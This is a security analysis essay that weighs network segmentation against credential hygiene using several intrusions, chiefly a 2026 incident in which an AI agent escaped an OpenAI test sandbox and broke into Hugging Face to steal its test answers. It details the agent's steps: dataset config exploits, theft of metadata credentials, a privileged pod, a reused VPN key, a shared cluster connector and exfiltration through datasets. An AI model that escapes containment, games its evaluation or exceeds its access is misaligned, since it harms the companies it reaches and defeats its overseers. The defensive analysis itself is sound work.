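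An AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agent had escaped from one of its isolated test environments. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the agent got in and moved between systems. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) go through that report step by step and comment on it. Delinea sells software for managing privileged accounts.

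The agent worked from a code sandbox it had taken over on another company's servers. That sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, so the agent submitted datasets with malicious configuration files, and a worker in a production Kubernetes pod processed them.

The agent used one dataset to read files from the worker's machine. HDF5, a scientific data format, lets a file keep its raw data elsewhere, and the agent pointed the dataset to files on that machine. The worker returned its source code and its environment variables, which included cloud keys and a database password, before the agent had run any code. Another dataset had a template in place of a number. The worker evaluated the template, which let the agent run Python inside the pod.

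The worker was in much the same position as the browser pod in the reference deployment, although it was not a browser. Both run inside a production cluster and handle content from strangers, and both start with a service account token and a route to the metadata service unless someone removes them.

The agent had first tried to make the worker fetch the metadata service's address. The worker's software kept a list of permitted addresses and rejected every attempt, according to Delinea. Once the agent could run its own code in the pod, that code could bypass the list and contact the metadata service directly. A network filter outside the pod would have blocked the connection in both cases.

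The metadata service gave the agent the node's cloud credentials, which it used to authenticate to the Kubernetes API server as the node. It then requested tokens belonging to a storage driver, a component that connects pods to their disks, and the server issued tokens that lasted 24 hours. The storage driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected privileged ones, so the agent started a privileged pod with access to the node's files and became root on the node. It then occupied eleven nodes with programs that restarted themselves, so deleting its pods would not have removed it.

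The agent did not need a flaw in Kubernetes for any of this. It used documented features and permissions that were too broad.

Blocking pods from the metadata service would have cut this chain near its start. Delinea calls that block "the single highest-leverage cut in the whole chain". The agent might still have found another way, since it already had the cloud keys from the worker's environment and the pod's own token.

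Blocking the pod from the API server would probably have helped less. The agent also probed the API server's public address, and Everywan reports that over a period of about six hours the agent used the node's cloud credentials from machines outside Hugging Face. The pod's network rules could not have affected those requests.

### The keys that joined separate systems

The agent started its privileged pod at 19:53 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Six minutes later it logged in to an internal MongoDB database with the password from the worker's environment. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent changed the data or copied it in bulk.

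A filter between the worker and this database would probably not have prevented the login. The worker presumably had the password because it used the database, so the operator would have had to allow the connection. By then the agent also controlled the node, so a policy on the worker's pod no longer restricted it.

Between 20:23 and 21:32 the agent read the cluster's Secrets. One of them held 136 keys, two of which gave access to systems outside the cluster.

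One was an enrolment key for Tailscale, a mesh VPN, which joins machines in different places into one private network and has access rules that control which of them may connect. NetFoundry's *Hugging Face Breach* describes the key as reusable and non-expiring. The agent used it to enrol devices 181 times, mostly from the outside sandbox. The VPN's rules allowed new devices to reach the internal networks where Hugging Face automatically builds and tests software. The agent had therefore given the sandbox a route into the company, which it initially lacked, without changing any firewall rules.

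The other key belonged to an internal connector that gave programs access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for this connector on several clusters, with unlimited rights on each. At 22:43, one request to the connector returned the addresses and certificates of every cluster behind it. The agent gained full control of two clusters within one second and reached most of the others that accepted the credential.

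The agent went from the privileged pod to controlling other clusters in less than three hours, although separate clusters normally contain a takeover better than network policies do. The connector gave it both the route and the authorisation. A firewall between the clusters would have helped only if it had also stopped the agent from reaching the connector.

The stolen secrets also included a key for signing identity tokens, which let the agent issue its own valid tokens instead of stealing more. Hugging Face saw the agent use these tokens only to read the company's private datasets. The agent also obtained permission to change some internal code repositories and proposed a change aimed at the build system. According to trackr.live, a rule about what the build system may run stopped that attempt.

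### What stopped the agent

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agent took from July 9 to 13. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). Only 271, or about 1.5%, came from the phases in which the agent moved through internal systems. A persistent attacker needs only a few successes, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how well the network was defended.

The agent tried twice to reach the production database behind Hugging Face's main site, and both attempts timed out. The database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses. Network isolation therefore stopped an attacker that had already taken over much of the company's infrastructure. It is unclear whether the agent had a valid password for the database, so other defences might have stopped it even without isolation.

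Elsewhere, permissions stopped the agent. The node's cloud role did not allow any of the agent's requests to change cloud resources. The destructive requests were dry runs, in which the provider checks an action without performing it, so the refusals protected Hugging Face from what the agent might have done next. Hugging Face's systems also denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys.

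A filter on outgoing internet traffic would have been of limited use, because the agent sent the output of its commands through Hugging Face's own API into datasets it controlled, then read them from outside. At the network level, this was traffic to the company's own service. A compromised browser could similarly return stolen data in its answers to the orchestrator.

Hugging Face's detection software connected the warning signs but did not rate them as severe enough to alert the on-call staff. The company eventually found the intrusion and cut the agent off. The only customer content the agent had reached was five datasets, which appeared to contain material related to its test.

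### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes and put stricter checks on new pods, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Delinea lists further changes from the later timeline. Pods can no longer reach the metadata service. Hugging Face shut down the shared connector and began to rebuild it. It also moved more programs from fixed keys to credentials tied to each workload, and it plans to restrict the networks from which credentials will work.

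During the clean-up, Hugging Face replaced credentials even on clusters that the agent had never entered, and it wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. Delinea argues that long-lived, shared keys forced Hugging Face to do this, because it could not rule out that someone holding them had entered other systems. Filters that log connections would have helped rule out some internal systems, but not services that accept the same keys over the internet.

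Tailscale responded that the agent had not exploited any flaw in its product, but that "we should have been able to prevent it anyway". It mostly suggests changes to how credentials are handled, such as issuing short-lived ones or having a proxy add them to requests, as Vercel's firewall does. NetFoundry, which competes with Tailscale, recommends single-use enrolment keys and a Tailscale feature that requires a signature from a trusted key for each new device. With that feature on, the stolen enrolment key would not have been enough to join the network.

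Hugging Face's worker needed a database and held its password. The browser in the reference deployment needs neither, so it would be easier to isolate. It would have no mounted token, no passwords in its environment, its own service account with no permissions, and the default-deny policy described earlier. From that browser, the agent could not have taken most of the steps it took on July 11. To go further, it would have needed a flaw in the proxy or DNS service, or a way out of the container such as a kernel flaw. At Hugging Face, it escaped its container by requesting a privileged pod from the API server.

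### From a notebook server to a database

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig's researchers observed on May 10, 2026. It began at a marimo notebook, a web application for writing and running Python, rather than at a browser. The notebook server accepted connections from the internet and had a flaw, CVE-2026-39987, that gave a command line to anyone who connected. Clark concludes from the commands that an AI agent chose the later steps as it went. Clark does not name the victim or say whether the systems belonged to a working business.

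The attack took four moves:

- The attacker searched the notebook server's files and environment variables and found two sets of cloud credentials.
- Using these from elsewhere on the internet, the attacker retrieved an SSH key from AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing passwords and keys.
- The key opened a bastion, a server that staff use as the controlled way into a private network.
- A file on the bastion held the password of an internal PostgreSQL database, and the attacker copied the database's contents.

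Clark gives the total time as under an hour, but the timestamps span about 69 minutes. Most of that was a pause after the attacker left the notebook. The first request to AWS came at 19:26:31 and the last database command at 19:32:23, less than six minutes later. A security team that started responding when the stolen credentials first appeared would have had very little time.

Nothing on the bastion identified the application, so the attacking agent did not know what the database was for and guessed the names of likely tables, including one for credentials. It also read the password from one command's output and used it in the next command. Infection Monkey, the fixed program from the earlier segmentation test, could not have adapted like this.

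A filter between the notebook and the database would not have stopped this attack. Clark reports no attempt to connect directly, and the attacker reached the database through a public cloud service and then a server with legitimate access to it, a route that bypasses such a filter. An egress filter on the notebook would not have prevented the theft of the cloud credentials either, because the attacker read them over the same incoming connection that had opened the command line.

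Filters in two other places could have helped. The attacker logged in to the bastion from six addresses belonging to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code around the world, so the bastion must have accepted connections from the public internet. If it had allowed only the company's own addresses, the attacker could not have used the SSH key from Cloudflare's. The company could also have configured AWS to reject requests that used the company's credentials from unfamiliar networks.

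The attacker sent 12 requests to AWS from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, which evades a defender who looks for many requests from one address. A list of permitted addresses would still have blocked the requests, since none of the 11 would be on it.

Clark recommends updating marimo, restricting access to its command-line feature and replacing any credentials that an exposed server could read. These measures address the entry point, but anyone who obtains the bastion's key in some other way can still access the bastion.

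### Browser exploits against Coinbase staff

The Coinbase attack began in browsers on employees' computers, not on servers. On May 30, 2019, about a dozen employees received emails from someone posing as a research grants administrator at the University of Cambridge, according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase Sets Out How It Foiled a 'Sophisticated' Hacking Attack*. The emails mentioned the employees' past work and asked for help judging projects for an award. The attackers had conversations with several employees before using the exploits.

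The attackers combined two flaws in Firefox that had no fix at the time. One let a web page run code in the browser, and the other let that code escape the sandbox. Philip Martin, Coinbase's head of security, announced that the company had detected and blocked the attempt on Monday, June 17. Tenable's *CVE-2019-11707, CVE-2019-11708* reports that Martin said the attackers had also targeted other cryptocurrency organisations, and that Coinbase had shared technical signs of the attack to help them look for it.

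The Block's *Coinbase detected and blocked attempted attack on user funds* quotes a report that the attackers could have gone on to Coinbase's internal network and stolen funds. Obsidian Security's *Building the World’s Most Trusted Cryptocurrency Platform*, which introduces an interview with Martin, says they instead went from the employee's computer to the company's cloud services and looked for logged-in sessions to take over. This suggests that the exploits worked on at least one machine before Coinbase intervened.

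Detection stopped this attack, so it didn't test Coinbase's internal filters. But it does show that such filters can't stop someone from using a stolen session with an outside email or file-storage service. The browser holds the session and the service is on the public internet, so the thief doesn't need to cross the company's network.

Remote browser isolation would have helped only if employees had kept their work sessions out of the isolated browser. If they opened strangers' links and company accounts in the same browser, moving it to a remote server would have moved the sessions too. A server-side browser has the same weakness if it searches the open web for one task and uses a logged-in company account for another.

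### SingHealth and the separation of web browsing

The SingHealth attacker got into the network around August 23, 2017, by infecting workstations, "most likely through phishing attacks", according to the official inquiry's summary as quoted by barnoldlaw (2019). Phishing can use a web page or an infected attachment, so the attacker may have entered through a browser, but this is not proven.

The attacker waited several months. Between December 2017 and June 2018 they moved through the network, took over many user and administrator accounts, and reached Citrix servers at Singapore General Hospital. These servers, which run applications that staff use from other computers, were connected to the patient records database. The attacker copied data from the database between June 27 and July 4, 2018, according to BTW Media.

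The theft affected about 1.5 million patients, and the attacker repeatedly searched for the prime minister's records, according to the *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The inquiry named the open network connection between the Citrix servers and the database as a weakness, OpenGov Asia reports. It also found that the servers were poorly protected and that nobody had fixed problems identified in early 2017.

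On July 20, the day the government announced the breach, public hospitals introduced internet surfing separation, which prevents computers on the internal network from browsing the web. Singapore had already made a similar change for most civil servants in 2017. Separation is meant to keep infected web pages away from internal systems. It can also cut off an attacker who gets in by another route, because a workstation without internet access cannot easily receive instructions or send out stolen files.

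BSI's browser design also bars internal machines from contacting the web directly. If the SingHealth infection came by email, that ban would have mattered most, because it would have hindered the attacker's remote control during the ten months before the theft.

Isolation adds work for staff and for the people who maintain the internal systems. A doctor who wants to check a medical website has to use another computer or a remote browser, and moving a file between the internal network and the internet takes an extra step. Hospital software that depends on an outside service needs an exception, and each exception is a possible path for an attacker. Staff who find this too slow may carry files across on their own devices. Isolation would slow an AI assistant little by comparison, because its browser can run elsewhere and return text to it automatically.

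The effect of the separation is unclear. According to BTW Media, the inquiry treated July 20 as the end of the attack. But the confirmed copying had stopped on July 4. The *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack*, from Singapore's Ministry of Health, says that after the discovery the hospitals' IT provider also blocked connections to the attacker's suspected control servers, reinstalled servers from clean copies and disabled the tool that the attacker had used to get in. Any of these measures could have ended the attacker's access. The ministry described the separation at that stage as temporary.

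Separation also left the link between the Citrix servers and the database in place. An attacker who got in through a supplier's connection or an infected USB stick could still have used that link, although getting the data out would have been harder.

### Credentials or network filters

Delinea holds that the agent in the Hugging Face intrusion never had to defeat an authentication check, because it kept finding credentials that worked. trackr.live similarly finds that nearly every move after the entry used a valid credential or a permission that Hugging Face had already granted. Some vendors go further and conclude that segmentation does little against AI agents, because a filter has to let legitimate users through and the agent looks like one.

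The usual reply is that a stolen credential is useless against a service the attacker cannot reach. Both claims sound plausible in general, so it helps to check them against individual steps of the attacks.

| Step | Could a network filter have stopped it? | Could a change to credentials or permissions have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: the worker reveals its environment variables | No | Yes, if they had held no keys |
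| Hugging Face: the pod obtains the node's cloud credentials | Yes | No, but a narrower role would have made them less useful |
| Hugging Face: the agent logs in to MongoDB | Probably not, because the worker used that database | Perhaps, with a password that expired quickly |
| Hugging Face: outside devices join the VPN | No, because the key itself opened the way in | Yes, with signed enrolment |
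| Hugging Face: the agent takes over other clusters | Perhaps, if few machines could reach the connector | Yes, with separate and limited credentials |
| Sysdig: the attacker logs in to the bastion | Yes, by closing it to the internet | Yes, if the stolen cloud credentials could not have read the SSH key |
| Sysdig: the attacker copies the database from the bastion | No, because the bastion was the permitted route | Yes, if the bastion had not stored the password |
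| SingHealth: the attacker queries the patient database | Yes, if the hospital could have done without the link | Unclear, because the attacker had many accounts |

The claim that segmentation does little is wrong about the bastion, where a simple address filter would have kept the attacker out even though they had a genuine key. The production database at Hugging Face is also evidence against the claim, because the agent's connection timed out before the database could check a password. Delinea counts this among the times when "authorization" held, but a private link and a list of permitted addresses are network controls.

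Delinea's count of the steps has a similar problem. Delinea says that ten of the twelve steps read credentials, but it labels only four as reads. It labels four others as access, and most of those involved connecting to a database, a VPN or a connector. To make these connections, the agent needed a network route as well as a credential that gave it permission.

The reply assumes that credentials and routes are separate, but the VPN key was a credential that let anyone who held it create a new route. The reply also doesn't cover services on the public internet, such as AWS Secrets Manager, GitHub and the cloud services the Coinbase attackers wanted. And it gives no protection on a connection the business needs, such as the one from the bastion to its database, so the stolen-password problem from the attack graphs remains.

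The companies' recommendations are less divided than the argument suggests. Delinea sells identity products, but its top recommendation is to block pods from the metadata service, which a network rule can do. Most of Tailscale's advice is about shorter-lived and better-hidden credentials, although it sells a networking product. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, emphasises isolation but expects any sandbox to fail eventually, and so wants further barriers and monitoring behind it.

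An operator can also combine the two with a data perimeter that accepts credentials only from expected networks. Requests using Hugging Face's node credentials reached AWS from two outside hosting companies, and nothing rejected them because of their origin. A rule that accepted the credentials only from the node's normal network would have blocked those requests, even though the credentials were valid. It would also have protected services that have to stay on the public internet, which an ordinary internal filter cannot protect.

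Such a rule still allows any connection from inside the permitted network. The agent logged in to MongoDB after gaining root on one of Hugging Face's own nodes, so its connection probably came from a permitted address. In that case, only a faster response or a database account with fewer permissions would have limited what the agent could read.
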